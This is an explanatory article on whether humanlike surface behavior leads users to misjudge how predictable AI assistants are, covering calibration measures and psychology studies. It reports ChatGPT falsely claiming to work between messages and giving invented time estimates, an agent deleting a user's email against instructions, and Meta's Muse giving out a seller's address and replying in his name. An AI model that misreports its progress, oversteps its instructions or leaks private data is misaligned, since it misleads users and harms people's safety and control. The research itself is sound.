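# Does humanlike surface behavior make users misjudge how predictable an AI system is?

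## What does it mean to misjudge how predictable an AI system is?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that answer requests in ordinary language. Most of them seem like people. They write fluent prose in the first person, apologize, encourage, and keep much the same character from one conversation to the next. Psychologists, economists and researchers in human-computer interaction study how this affects users, including their predictions of what an assistant will do. Anyone who gives an assistant a task makes a forecast about what it will do, or whether it will succeed, in a case not yet seen. The forecast can be wrong, and the user can also be too confident in it.

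TechRadar's *I can’t actually keep working on a long, manual task like this*, a first-person account by one of the site's editors, gives a small example. He wanted a spreadsheet made from nine photographs of printed tables, with about 250 entries in all, listing early British black belts in Brazilian jiu-jitsu. ChatGPT recommended that it do the transcription itself and said its next message would contain a download link. An hour later he asked how much longer it would take. ChatGPT replied "About 2–3 hours" and mentioned the column layout it would assume in the meantime. He went to watch television, and the next day there was no spreadsheet. ChatGPT could not have been working on it between messages, because in that mode the program computes only while it is producing a reply.

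His forecast would have been a good one for a colleague, since someone who names a number of hours and a column layout is normally working on the job. Predicting an AI system from what would hold for a person is called human projection, and he lost a day because of it. One anecdote can't show how much ChatGPT's humanlike manner contributed to the mistake, because the reply also contained a false statement, and people believe false information from sources that aren't humanlike, such as train timetables. Still, the false statement was worded like a progress report from a helpful coworker, and he treated it as one.

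Asking for an explanation only partly cleared things up. ChatGPT now said that it could not keep working once a message had ended, but it added that his question about timing had "paused the build", which implied that there was a build. After more failed attempts, a reply finally acknowledged that the earlier talk of a first stage "in progress" had given him a false impression. The novelist Tim Chapman, in *Is Your New Proofreader Out To Destroy Humankind?*, describes three days of similar false claims. He had asked ChatGPT to flag punctuation errors in two manuscripts, and each time he checked, it said it needed another hour or two. When he asked whether it was being honest, it apologized, with expressions of regret and shame, and said that it had not started. He told it to do the job at once, and it finished in under five minutes. Chapman had misjudged the system both by believing it was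 working when it was not and by coming to expect the job to take far longer than it did.

### Where the voice comes from

These assistants run on a language model, which takes in text and computes a probability for every fragment of text that might come next. Software picks one fragment, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. "About 2–3 hours" is a likely continuation when someone has asked how long a big transcription will take, and nothing in this basic procedure checks whether a job is in progress. In *ChatGPT can’t give me a timeframe properly*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one user had waited two days after getting an estimate of 30 to 45 seconds, and another explained that such figures are guesses.

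Developers build an assistant's consistent character, or persona, in stages. They first train the model on a large body of human writing, so that it can continue a text in almost any voice, from a legal notice to a teenager's diary. Then they train it further on examples and ratings of good replies, which makes one voice much more likely than the rest. Finally, the company that runs the product can add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user usually doesn't see. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's description of ChatGPT's study mode, which runs on "custom system instructions" that the company wrote with teachers and other specialists to encourage participation and foster curiosity. The patient tutor in that product is a general model following added instructions. A company can also use the system prompt to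 tell the model that it cannot work in the background and must not promise to. Because the instructions for tone are separate from those about the system's limits, a product can have a friendly tone without giving a true account of its limits, or the reverse.

An assistant with a steady persona can still behave inconsistently. Most products choose each fragment of text partly at random, weighted by the probabilities, so the same question can get a right answer on Monday and a wrong one on Tuesday. Rephrasing the question also shifts the probabilities, sometimes enough to change the answer. An assistant's behavior also depends on the software around the model. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, explains that AI agents use the same kind of model as chatbots but run it in a loop, so that it can take further steps while the user is away. Users therefore can't tell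 from how an assistant talks whether it can keep working overnight.

Experts can also misjudge how predictable an AI system is. Summer Yue works on safety and alignment (keeping AI systems to what people intend) at Meta. Goldman (2026) reports that Yue tested an agent called OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. When she then gave it access to her real inbox, it deleted her mail in bulk, despite her instruction to ask before acting. Yue was responsible for overseeing the agent, but she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the session had outgrown the amount of text the model can take in at once, so the software compressed the earlier text to make room, and her instruction was lost.

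She based her forecast on a track record, and charm played no visible part. People can misjudge AI systems for reasons unrelated to humanlike presentation, so a study that attributes these errors to presentation has to show what presentation adds.

### The cue and the attribution

Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, complain that researchers on robots use "anthropomorphic" both for how a machine looks and for what people make of it. They propose using separate terms. Humanlikeness is the degree to which a design includes elements meant to mimic human traits, features or behavior. Anthropomorphism is the psychological process by which someone attributes human properties or mental states to something that is not human. A humanlike cue is a design element that mimics a human in this way, such as a name, a voice, the word "I" or a typing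 effect.

Their example is a robot with eyes on the front of its head that moves away when a person approaches. One observer concludes that it is frightened. Another thinks it is politely making way. An engineer who knows that the eyes are there for effect may not attribute any mental state to it. The cue is the same for all three, but the attributions lead to different predictions. A frightened robot should back off even in an empty hall, where a polite one would have no reason to. If the robot actually follows a rule about minimum distance, the first two observers may predict it well in a corridor but mispredict it elsewhere.

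The phrase "meant to mimic" fits language models poorly, because much of what sounds human in their output comes from the human writing they learned from, and designers may not have chosen it. It makes more sense to count any feature that resembles a person as a cue, whether or not anyone intended it, and to ask separately who could remove it.

The distinction also affects what a measurement can show. Some instruments measure only the design. The ABOT database, for instance, scores robots on sixteen humanlike features of appearance. Others measure the person, such as a thirty-item questionnaire on how readily someone attributes emotions, intentions or free will to technology, animals and nature. People use the well-known Godspeed questionnaire to rate a particular robot, but as Phillips and de Visser point out, its anthropomorphism section mixes items about appearance with items about attribution.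 If scores on that section rise along with trust, a designer can't tell whether trust rose because of the robot's appearance or because of the mind people attributed to it. Phillips and de Visser also list a scale for responses to AI agents that includes a trust subscale. Using its total score to show that anthropomorphism goes with trust would partly correlate trust with itself.

Attributions change with experience as well. In the account Phillips and de Visser give, the cue shapes the first impression, and then the machine's behavior confirms or corrects it. That gives some reason for caution about experiments that last ten minutes. (Why people reach for human explanations in the first place is a question with its own literature; many psychologists regard it as a default way of making sense of things.)

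### A wrong forecast, too much confidence, misplaced reliance

In everyday speech, "I misjudged it" can refer to several different mistakes. One is a wrong forecast, as when a user expects a spreadsheet and doesn't get one. Another is overconfidence, which means being right less often than one's confidence implies. A single case can't reveal overconfidence, because someone who is justifiably 90% sure will still be wrong one time in ten. A third is misplaced reliance. Reliance is what a user does with a system, such as following its advice or delegating a task to it, and it is misplaced when they trust the system where they should have checked, or do by hand what it would have done well.

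A user's expectation of what an AI system will do can differ from what it does, as happened to Matt Robb, a Toronto technology reviewer who let Muse, Meta's personal agent, handle his messages on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed to sell a keyboard and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived, Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, though Robb did not know about the visit. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Guardian, says that Robb had chosen "Allow Always" over "Allow One Time" on a permission screen, thinking that Muse would still ask him before it accepted offers. He relied on Muse because of this wrong forecast. The wording of the screen may explain his mistake as well as anything in Muse's manner does. Meta's David Singleton said that in earlier reports of this kind, Muse had turned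 out to be following instructions and asking permission correctly.

*Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a contrite message in which Muse told Robb that the false reply to the buyer "is on me". From a person, those words would be some evidence that it won't happen again. Whatever Robb expected, he did not rely on the apology. He told Muse to stop giving out his address and then asked friends to test it. By his account, it gave the address to five of them.

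Someone can also predict a system's behavior accurately and still rely on it poorly. Suppose a bookkeeper knows that a system gets one invoice in twenty wrong, but pays them all without checking in order to finish work early. The bookkeeper has no mistaken belief about the system.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, make the separation explicit in their notation. They write b(x|f) for a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly. The person uses these beliefs to decide what to give the model, for example every question where b(x|f) is above some threshold. How well the model performs in use depends on its ability and on which questions people give it.

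As a result, a more capable model can perform worse in use, which they illustrate with two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, a gap no human student would have. Suppose users judge the first model correctly and give it only arithmetic, but conclude that the second is good at mathematics and give it all three subjects in equal parts. The first then gets everything right, while the second fails a third of the time because its unusual mix of abilities led users to misjudge what it could do.

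### Putting numbers on it

Perceived predictability is how well a user believes they can forecast a system. To find out whether that belief is too high, a researcher needs forecasts with confidence attached, and then needs to see what happens. The simplest measure of overestimated predictability is a subtraction:

overestimated predictability = mean stated confidence − share of forecasts that come true

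Suppose a user makes 20 forecasts about an assistant, is 90% confident in each, and gets 13 right. That is 65%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 25 percentage points. Bad luck is a poor explanation, because if each forecast really had a 90% chance and they were independent, 13 or fewer would come true only about once in 400 such series. With 16 right, the gap would be 10 points. Luck alone would produce a result at least that bad about 13% of the time, so small studies of confidence need careful reading.

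The gap can also hide mistakes, because it is an average. Suppose someone is 90% sure of each of ten forecasts and gets five right, then 50% sure of each of ten others and gets nine right. Mean confidence is 70% and 14 of the 20 forecasts came true, so the gap is zero, even though the person was less accurate when more confident. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of judgments that turn out right, has to hold at each level of confidence. For example, about nine in ten of the forecasts made at 90% should come true.

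The Brier score detects such cases. The forecaster states a probability p that the system will succeed, and the outcome counts as 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the squared difference between p and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts, and lower is better.

If a system succeeds 70% of the time, a user who always forecasts 70% is off by 0.3 when it succeeds and by 0.7 when it fails, so the average squared error is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A user who always forecasts 95% has a squared error of only 0.0025 for each success but 0.9025 for each failure. The average is 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025, or about 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 that someone who knew nothing about the system would get by always forecasting 50%.

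For a constant forecast p and a success rate r, the expected score works out to

r(1 − r) + (p − r)²

The first part comes from the system's own variability. If its failures follow no detectable pattern, nobody can score below 0.21 in this example. The second part, 0.25 squared or about 0.06, comes from misplaced confidence. If the system succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 50% of the time on the other half, a user who knows which tasks are which scores 0.17, better than either of the two users above. This user and the one who always says 70% are both perfectly calibrated, but only this user knows when to check the work.

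### What studies actually measure

The most direct way to measure people's expectations of a model is to ask them. Vafa and colleagues had people state how likely a language model was to answer a given question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments across 79 kinds of task. Each participant received a flat $2.50 for 15 pairs of predictions, so nobody earned more by being accurate. The researchers did not name a specific model in the survey. In later rounds, they favored pairs of questions likely to change people's minds, which suits a study of how people generalize but makes the data unrepresentative of ordinary use.

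Incentivized forecasts tie pay to accuracy. The Brier score suits this because, by the formula above, the expected penalty is smallest when p equals r, so participants maximize their expected earnings by reporting what they really believe. The researcher still has to know what the system did in each case, which is easy for multiple-choice questions but much harder for questions such as whether it will be tactful with a user's landlord.

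Other studies infer beliefs from behavior. In a delegation experiment, participants choose between doing a task themselves and giving it to the system, often with pay that depends on the result. This is closer to real use, but the choice depends on more than the participant's forecast. A user who thinks an assistant is right 80% of the time may let it plan a picnic but not prepare a tax return. If a warmer voice increases delegation, people may expect the system to succeed more often, or they may expect the same success rate and enjoy interacting with it more.

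In studies of advice taking, a participant makes an estimate, sees the system's, and then gives a final answer. Researchers calculate how far the participant moved toward the advice. Someone who starts at 100, sees advice of 160 and ends at 145 has moved three quarters of the way. Whether that was wise depends on how good the advice and the first guess were, so the figure alone doesn't measure error.

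Researchers also often use questionnaires, because they are cheap. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (Gulati and Oliver, 2026) summarizes the usual definition of trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability because of positive expectations about another's intentions or behavior. Some trust scales include one or two items on predictability, in which people rate their agreement with a statement like "I know what this system will do next". Such an item measures perceived predictability, but it can't show whether the person does know what the system will do. If researchers average it with items on honesty and competence, perceived predictability is also hard to recover from the combined score.

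Gulati and Oliver stress that people can trust a system without understanding it accurately. Factory operators learn a machine's limits through training and long observation, whereas chatbot users, they argue, rely on fluency, courtesy and other social signals, and end up with trust that is "higher, faster, and less calibrated". The argument is plausible, but their position paper has no data of its own. Showing that trust is "less calibrated" would require comparing users' beliefs about a system with its performance, and a trust score measures only the beliefs.

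Suppose a friendlier voice raises users' average forecast of success from 60% to 85%, and their trust ratings rise too. If the system succeeds 90% of the time, their forecasts become more accurate, and the expected Brier score improves from 0.18 to about 0.09. If it succeeds only 60% of the time, the score worsens from 0.24 to about 0.30. The trust ratings would be the same in both cases. Trust can also rise without any change in the forecast, because people have come to like the system or think it means well.

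To show that a humanlike cue makes users' forecasts worse, an experiment has to vary only the cue between two groups and keep the system's behavior otherwise the same. Both groups then give probabilities for what the system will do in the same unseen cases, and the researchers score these forecasts against what it does. They can give users a trust questionnaire afterwards.

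## Why do people explain machines as if they had minds?

People explain machines in mental terms partly because this often gives correct predictions with very little effort. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method the intentional stance, and *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) quotes the steps he gave in his 1987 book of that name. The person making the prediction decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose. They then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

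Suppose a pawn is attacking a chess program's queen. An opponent who has never seen the code can treat the program as a player that knows the rules and wants to win, and can predict within seconds that it will move the queen. Dennett contrasted this with predicting a thing from its physics or from its design. A physicist could in principle work out the move from the voltages in the chip, and a programmer could work it out from the code. But the program may examine millions of positions before it moves, so neither could do the calculations by hand in time.

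The intentional stance works for a chess program because its programmers built it to pick moves that help it win, so nearly everything it does serves that goal. But the stance narrows down the program's next move much more in some positions than in others. When only one move saves the queen, the stance predicts that move. In a quiet position with thirty legal moves, it might rule out twenty blunders and give no reason to prefer any of the other ten.

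Predicting a machine's behavior from its goal fails where its design gets in the way of that goal. Early chess programs searched only a limited number of moves ahead. When such a program was bound to lose a piece, it would sometimes sacrifice pawns to delay the loss until it fell beyond the last move the program examined, and then score the position as if the piece were safe. An opponent who expected a rational player would have predicted that the program would give up the piece and keep its pawns, while someone who knew about the search limit could have predicted the sacrifices.

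The TechRadar editor's mistaken forecast about his spreadsheet fits the same procedure, because an agent that wants to deliver a file and believes the job takes two or three hours should already be working on it. According to *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds to robots*, people who attribute goals and intentions to a nonhuman agent also assume that it is "rational, predictable, and consistent". A program that picks its words partly at random may lack all three qualities.

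Someone can take the intentional stance without expecting a machine to resemble a person. A chess player may predict a program's moves from its goal and still know that it won't tire in the fifth hour or panic when short of time. Expecting it to tire would be human projection, which researchers have also measured in people's forecasts of language models.

### When people attribute a mind

The philosopher David Hume thought that all people tend to see all beings as like themselves. Waytz thinks Hume overstated this, because people anthropomorphize some things and not others, and do it more at some times than others. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes that when they do it depends on three factors: what they already know about humans, their wish for company, and their wish to understand and control their surroundings.

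Most people know far more about people, and above all about themselves, than about any machine. When something brings that knowledge to mind, they use it to reason about the machine. Phillips and de Visser list several things that bring it to mind with robots, including a humanlike shape, a voice, gestures, and a sense that the robot belongs to the observer's own group. A humanlike cue in a machine's design can therefore lead users to attribute a mind to it. People who know how the machine works can reason from that knowledge instead. *Seeing Minds in Others* describes people falling back on intentional explanations of machines when they are very uncertain and have no better explanation, for example because they know little about computers.

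Wanting company can lead people to anthropomorphize even when they have nothing to explain. In one study that Phillips and de Visser describe, people who felt more disconnected from others were more likely to call their pets thoughtful, considerate and sympathetic. Reminding people of their social connections can reduce this tendency.

Psychologists call the remaining factor effectance motivation. The term comes from a 1959 paper by Robert White and refers to the wish to deal effectively with one's surroundings, which includes understanding, predicting and controlling things. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Nicholas Epley explains that a driver makes no inferences about a car that starts, but when it doesn't start, "then you give it a mind" and get angry at it. The desire for control varies by person and situation. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2014) contrasts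 friends, with whom people seek affiliation, with enemies, whose actions they try to anticipate. Both motives lead people to think about another's mind, so a person need not like a machine to attribute a mind to it.

If the theory is right, an assistant's unreliability should strengthen the impression that it has a mind. An assistant that speaks in the first person already makes users think of what they know about people. When it also answers the same question differently on two days, users have something to explain, and "it's being lazy today" comes easily.

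### Unpredictable gadgets

A good deal of evidence links anthropomorphism to a lack of control or predictability, but the older experiments often mix the two. In a 2003 study that Waytz describes, people watched marbles that an electromagnet could move. Those who operated the magnet rarely described the marbles as having intentions, while those who had no control over it did so significantly more often. Waytz's explanation is that control let people predict the marbles' movements, so they didn't need another cause. But the people without control also couldn't predict the movements, so we can't tell from the study which of the two mattered. Control and predictability can occur separately. A train passenger can predict the next stop without controlling the train, and someone using an AI assistant can stop a reply without knowing what the rest would have contained.

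Later studies varied predictability more directly. In one, people watched a video of two dogs and rated the one that moved less predictably as more humanlike. People with a strong general desire for control gave both dogs higher ratings. In another, people who expected to interact with an unpredictable robot anthropomorphized it more than people who expected a predictable one.

In 2010, Waytz, Epley, Cacioppo and three colleagues published the most thorough test. They first asked people how often their computers malfunctioned and how much they thought of the computers as having minds. People who reported more malfunctions attributed more mind to their computers. This is only a correlation. For example, people who think of a computer as moody may be quicker to notice or remember its faults.

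The experiments that followed deal with this problem. In three of them, participants evaluated gadgets or robots that operated either predictably or unpredictably, and each time they attributed more mental states to the unpredictable ones. The researchers also found more brain activity in regions associated with thinking about minds when people evaluated the unpredictable items. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* (Roberts, Handley and Polito, 2024) notes that participants in the gadget research worked from descriptions of the gadgets. Reading that an alarm clock is erratic is a milder experience than relying on an erratic one, so these results may not apply in the same way to a machine that someone uses every day.

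In another experiment in the series, everyone watched videos of the same robot, but the researchers paid a randomly chosen group to predict its behavior. The paid group rated the robot as more humanlike than the unpaid group did. This is better evidence for effectance motivation than the gadget studies are, because only the motive to predict differed between the groups. An erratic gadget differs from a reliable one in other ways too, and might simply seem more alive. An overseer, whose job is to anticipate what a system will do, is in a position more like that of the paid group, although none of these studies tested people who supervise machines for a living.

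At least one later experiment found no such effect. In *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization* (Heijnen, de Kleijn and Hommel, 2019), 53 people made head movements with a robot before doing a computer task alongside it. Half of them led, and the robot copied their movements in one session and moved at random in another. For the other half, the robot led with random movements, which people either copied or avoided copying.

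The robot did not seem more humanlike when it moved out of step, either in the questionnaires or in the amount of money people gave it in a sharing game. It should have if unpredictability leads people to see a mind, but this is only weak evidence against the theory. When the robot led, its movements were equally random in both sessions, so only about half the participants saw its predictability change. Even for them, the only change was in the way it turned its head.

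### Feeling able to predict

So people turn to anthropomorphism when they want to predict something. The 2010 research only partly tested whether this helps them predict, because it relied on participants' own ratings. Participants watched short films of animated shapes, a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a humanoid robot. The researchers told them to write about two of these in human terms and the other two objectively. After writing about each one, participants rated how well they understood it and how well they felt they could predict it. They gave higher ratings to the things they had written about in human terms.

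Those ratings measure perceived predictability. The researchers did not compare them with how accurately people could predict what the puppy or the alarm clock would do next, so actual predictions may have improved, worsened or stayed the same. The comparison also had no neutral condition, so it is unclear whether writing in human terms made people feel more able to predict or writing objectively made them notice how little they knew.

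Waytz does not settle whether anthropomorphism gives people real mastery or only an illusion of control, and asks whether someone who anthropomorphizes a chess computer is more likely to beat it. That probably depends on the position. Thinking of the program as a player that wants to win should help in most positions, but should mislead when the program's move depends on its search limit. Waytz gives reasons to expect some real benefit. Knowing what an agent wants is informative when it does want something, and people can often predict others quite well by assuming that others are like them. Both reasons are weaker for a machine whose abilities and limits are unlike a person's.

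Waytz cites studies in which describing the stock market in human terms, as if it had intentions, made people feel that its trends were more likely to continue. The descriptions changed what people expected to happen, as well as how well they felt they understood the market. These expectations were probably no more accurate, since a rise in prices on one day doesn't reliably predict a rise on the next. Waytz's explanation is that people see intentional behavior as skilled and expect skilled behavior to continue. Similarly, a user who describes an AI assistant as careful after it handles ten invoices correctly may be more confident about the eleventh than a user who says only that it got ten right, but these studies were about prices and did not test that.

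Roberts and colleagues looked for a similar connection during the coronavirus pandemic, among 289 people in the United Kingdom. They measured each person's general tendency to anthropomorphize and asked them to estimate the possible range of cases, deaths and the length of the pandemic. People who were more uncertain scored lower on anthropomorphism. The researchers had seen reasons to expect either result, since uncertainty might lead people to anthropomorphize, but anthropomorphism might also make the world seem more predictable. This was a correlation, so a third trait, such as a general dislike of ambiguity, could explain it. Feeling less uncertain is also an advantage only if the estimates are good. Someone who expects between 900 and 1,100 deaths sounds better informed than someone who expects between 500 and 3,000, but their estimate is worse if 2,000 people die.

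### Understanding people and understanding algorithms

People also overrate how well they understand one another. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) found that people think they understand how a human makes a decision better than how an algorithm does, even when both processes are opaque. The researchers argue that this happens because people project their intuitive sense of how they would make the decision onto other humans more than onto algorithms.

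People haven't seen the reasoning of a judge who decides whether to release a defendant on bail, any more than they have seen that of a program that computes a risk score. But most people can imagine being the judge. They would look at the charge, the defendant's record, and perhaps the defendant's behavior in court, so they feel that they know how the judge decides, even though the judge may be giving weight to things they would never consider. They have no such picture of the program.

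This suggests that a humanlike AI system could make users feel that they understand it when they do not. If users can imagine giving an assistant's answer themselves, they may feel that they know how it reached the answer, and so feel able to predict the next one. This is an inference, because Bonezzi and colleagues compared people with algorithms, not a humanlike algorithm with a plain one. Users also know that an assistant is a program, which might be enough to stop the projection. The study of the puppy and the alarm clock gives the inference some support, because people in it felt better able to predict things that they knew were not human. But the researchers had told them to write in human terms, whereas an assistant's manner can only encourage users to think in them.

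### Treating computers as social actors

In all the explanations so far, a person attributes something to the machine. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in the 1990s that people respond socially to computers without any such belief. Their idea, known as "computers are social actors", is that human brains evolved in a world where only living things, and mostly other people, gave rich social signals. When a computer gives a similar signal, such as praise, people automatically react as they would to a person. Nass and Youngme Moon later described this as responding to something as human while knowing that it doesn't warrant that response. *Talking body* cites supporting findings that people rated a computer more favorably when it was labeled a teammate and preferred computers that flattered them.

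The best-known experiment, published in 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. People tend to judge someone more kindly when that person asks "How did I do?" than when a third party asks. Nass and colleagues had students take a short lesson and a test on a computer, which then praised its own teaching. Ten students then evaluated that teaching on the same machine, ten on an identical machine in another room, and ten with pencil and paper. The groups were small, but the average rating was much higher on the same machine (5.6) than on the other one (4.5).

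Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people, following the original scripts, and found no politeness effect. The average was 5.7 in both groups. This result does not fit Reeves and Nass's strong claim that the response is automatic and holds for everyone, whatever their experience with computers.

The result can be read in other ways. Heyselaar points out that people now often assume all computers are connected, so participants may have been polite on both machines. The figures are consistent with that, since both averages are close to the one the original students gave when they answered on the computer they were rating. But the averages would look the same if nobody was being polite and everyone thought the lesson deserved a 5.7. Politeness is also only one of the social responses in the original research.

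Both experiments left out most humanlike cues by design. The computer called itself "this computer", never said "I", did not use the participant's name and showed no emotion. The failure to replicate is therefore evidence about a plain machine that gives praise, but only weak evidence about an assistant that chats, apologizes and makes jokes.

Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially to a technology while it is new and stop as they get used to it. In one study she cites, people talked to a chatbot over three weeks, and their ratings of its intimacy and likability fell with each conversation. She treats a robot in 2016 as novel, but robots in 2021 and a text chatbot from 2003 as familiar. This fits the results, but the explanation is hard to disprove because it's hard to say in advance which technologies count as new. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with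 LLMs* applies the same idea to language models and predicts that people will respond to them socially, because they are still emerging and give stronger social signals than a desktop computer could.

Responding socially to an AI system is weak evidence that a person mispredicts what it will do. Someone who says "please" to an assistant may be acting from habit, as people do when they apologize to a chair they bump into, and may still know exactly which of their spreadsheets the assistant will get wrong.

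## How well do people forecast what AI systems will do?

Several research teams have tested how well people forecast what an AI system will do. Most asked participants whether a system would answer a question correctly. One asked what a system would choose when there was no correct answer, such as how much money to give to a stranger. In both kinds of study, participants relied heavily on what a person would do, which misled them when the system behaved differently.

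### Easy mistakes and hard successes

When people judge how good someone is at mathematics, they consider which questions the person got right as well as how many. Someone who can't work out 7 × 8 probably can't solve a quadratic equation either, but someone who can't solve the equation may still be quite good at mathematics. The economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) call this the ability model in *Human Learning about AI*. It assumes that a person has one level of ability in a subject, that each question has one level of difficulty, and that the chance of a right answer rises with ability and falls with difficulty. So failing an easy question is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one, and passing a hard question is stronger evidence of high ability than passing an easy one. Designers of standardized tests make much the same assumptions when they score students.

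Suppose a tutor has a new student who is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong students get 98% of easy questions right and 60% of hard ones, while weak students get 80% and 15%. Before seeing any work, the tutor should put the student's chance of getting a hard question right at 37.5%. If the student then fails an easy question, that forecast should drop to 19%, because weak students fail easy questions ten times as often as strong ones. If the student instead fails a hard question, it should drop only to 29%. From the same 37.5%, a right answer to an easy question should raise the forecast slightly, to 40%, and a right answer to a hard one should raise it to 51%.

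The tutor's reasoning works because questions that are hard for one student are mostly hard for the others. To reason in the same way about an AI system, people need to know which questions are hard for the system. Dreyfuss and Raux propose that people fall back, wholly or partly, on what is hard for humans:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI system

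The number λ measures the degree of human projection on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, people know exactly what is hard for the system. At 1, they assume it has trouble wherever people do.

### Forecasting ChatGPT's math

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux needed questions whose difficulty for humans was a poor predictor of whether an AI system would answer them correctly. They gave adults online 414 multiple-choice questions from an international mathematics test for school students, and measured each question's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. Then they gave the same questions to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, August 2023 version). It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, but it failed about one question in five at every level of human difficulty, including questions that almost everyone got right.

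The researchers then asked 222 people to predict how a randomly chosen person had done and 911 people to predict how ChatGPT had done. Each participant tried to answer ten questions and stated the percentage chance that the person or ChatGPT had answered correctly. More accurate forecasts earned more money. Neither group knew about the other, and the instructions did not mention difficulty.

Participants' forecasts for ChatGPT fell from about 90% on the easiest questions to about 65% on the hardest, although the correct forecast was about 82% at every level of difficulty. For every ten-point rise in the share of people who got a question wrong, forecasts fell by about three points for ChatGPT and six or seven for a person. Participants also expected ChatGPT to do better overall, which could explain the smaller drop even if they fully projected human difficulty onto it. Dreyfuss and Raux found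 that among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, forecasts for a person fell at almost the same rate as those for ChatGPT.

Participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of success on average, very close to its real success rate. But they expected too much of it on easy questions and too little on hard ones. These errors nearly canceled out, so comparing only the averages would have missed them. In 43% of cases, participants gave ChatGPT a 100% chance of success. If it failed as often on those questions as on the rest, nearly one in five of these forecasts was wrong.

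The slope alone made forecasts only moderately less accurate. Forecasting 82% for every question would have given an expected Brier score of about 0.148 (lower is better), compared with 0.154 for forecasting 90% on the easiest questions and 0.177 for forecasting 65% on the hardest. The loss of accuracy would be larger for a system that failed most of the tasks people find easy.

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested how people learn from a single example. Participants forecast ChatGPT's answer to a hard question, saw how it had done on a different question, and then forecast again. They reacted much as a tutor would to a student's answer. A success on one of the hardest questions raised forecasts by roughly 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest, and a failure on an easy question lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. The example's difficulty should have made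 no difference, because ChatGPT's failures were unrelated to how hard people find the questions.

Dreyfuss and Raux use a mathematical model to show that more examples don't necessarily correct the mistake. Suppose a firm projects fully and gives an AI system only the tasks that its staff find hard. If the system outperforms the staff, the firm concludes that it is more able than they are and must be better at the easy tasks too, so the firm gives it every task. If the system does worse, the firm gives it none. The firm never settles on giving it only the hard tasks, even when that would be best, because a single level of ability can't explain a system that does better than people at hard tasks and worse at easy ones.

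The participants were not necessarily being unreasonable. They had no way of knowing that ChatGPT's results were unrelated to human difficulty, and Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection an error. For someone with little information, a rule that is often roughly right can be better than learning about every task separately. In some fields, human difficulty is a useful guide. In *SciPredict* (2026), language models were better at predicting the results of scientific experiments that people rated as easier to predict.

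### Mistakes that no person would make

People also judge a wrong answer by whether a sensible person could have given it. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each incoming question to the closest one in a prepared set and shows that question's prewritten answer. People have checked all of these answers, so when Dewey fails, it typically gives good advice about something else.

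One question in the study asked which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about whether to put the seat in the front or back of the car doesn't help, but a person in a hurry might have misunderstood the question that way. An answer about the best brand of baby food is just as useless, and hardly anyone would have given it. The baby food answer isn't necessarily a sign of a worse chatbot, because the chatbot, Dewey, doesn't measure similarity as a person would.

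The researchers had parents rate real failures for usefulness and for the chance that "a reasonable human" would misunderstand the question in the same way. They used these ratings to make five pairs of failures. The questions in each pair asked the same thing in different words, and the answers were equally useless, but one answer was much more reasonable. They then showed 905 parents and expecting parents three good answers from Dewey followed by two failures. About half saw reasonable failures and the rest saw unreasonable ones.

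After each answer, participants forecast how often Dewey would answer a random parenting question correctly and rated how much they trusted it. The failures lowered both measures in both groups, but forecasts fell by 80% more and trust by 75% more among those who saw the unreasonable failures. At the end, 39% of this group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. In the following three weeks, 1.3% of this group (about six people) and 3.3% of the other group (about fifteen) used Dewey. With so few users, the evidence on actual use is limited.

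Both groups were forecasting the same chatbot, so at least one group's average forecast was wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux think the unreasonable failures misled people more, because parents rated most of Dewey's answers as very useful. If they are right, human projection made people underrate Dewey, whereas it made the math participants overrate ChatGPT on easy questions.

### From one answer to the next

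Vafa and colleagues' survey covered a wider range of subjects, from law to logic puzzles. They use the term "human generalization function" for how people generalize from one of a model's answers to another. A person starts with a belief, b(x|f), that model f will answer question x correctly. The function, b(x|x′, f), gives the person's revised belief after seeing the model's response to another question, x′.

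For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model answer one did not change people's beliefs about how it would do on the other. For example, a model's answer to a question about a television sitcom gives people little reason to revise their opinion of its arithmetic. The researchers therefore concentrated on related questions when collecting their 18,972 judgments.

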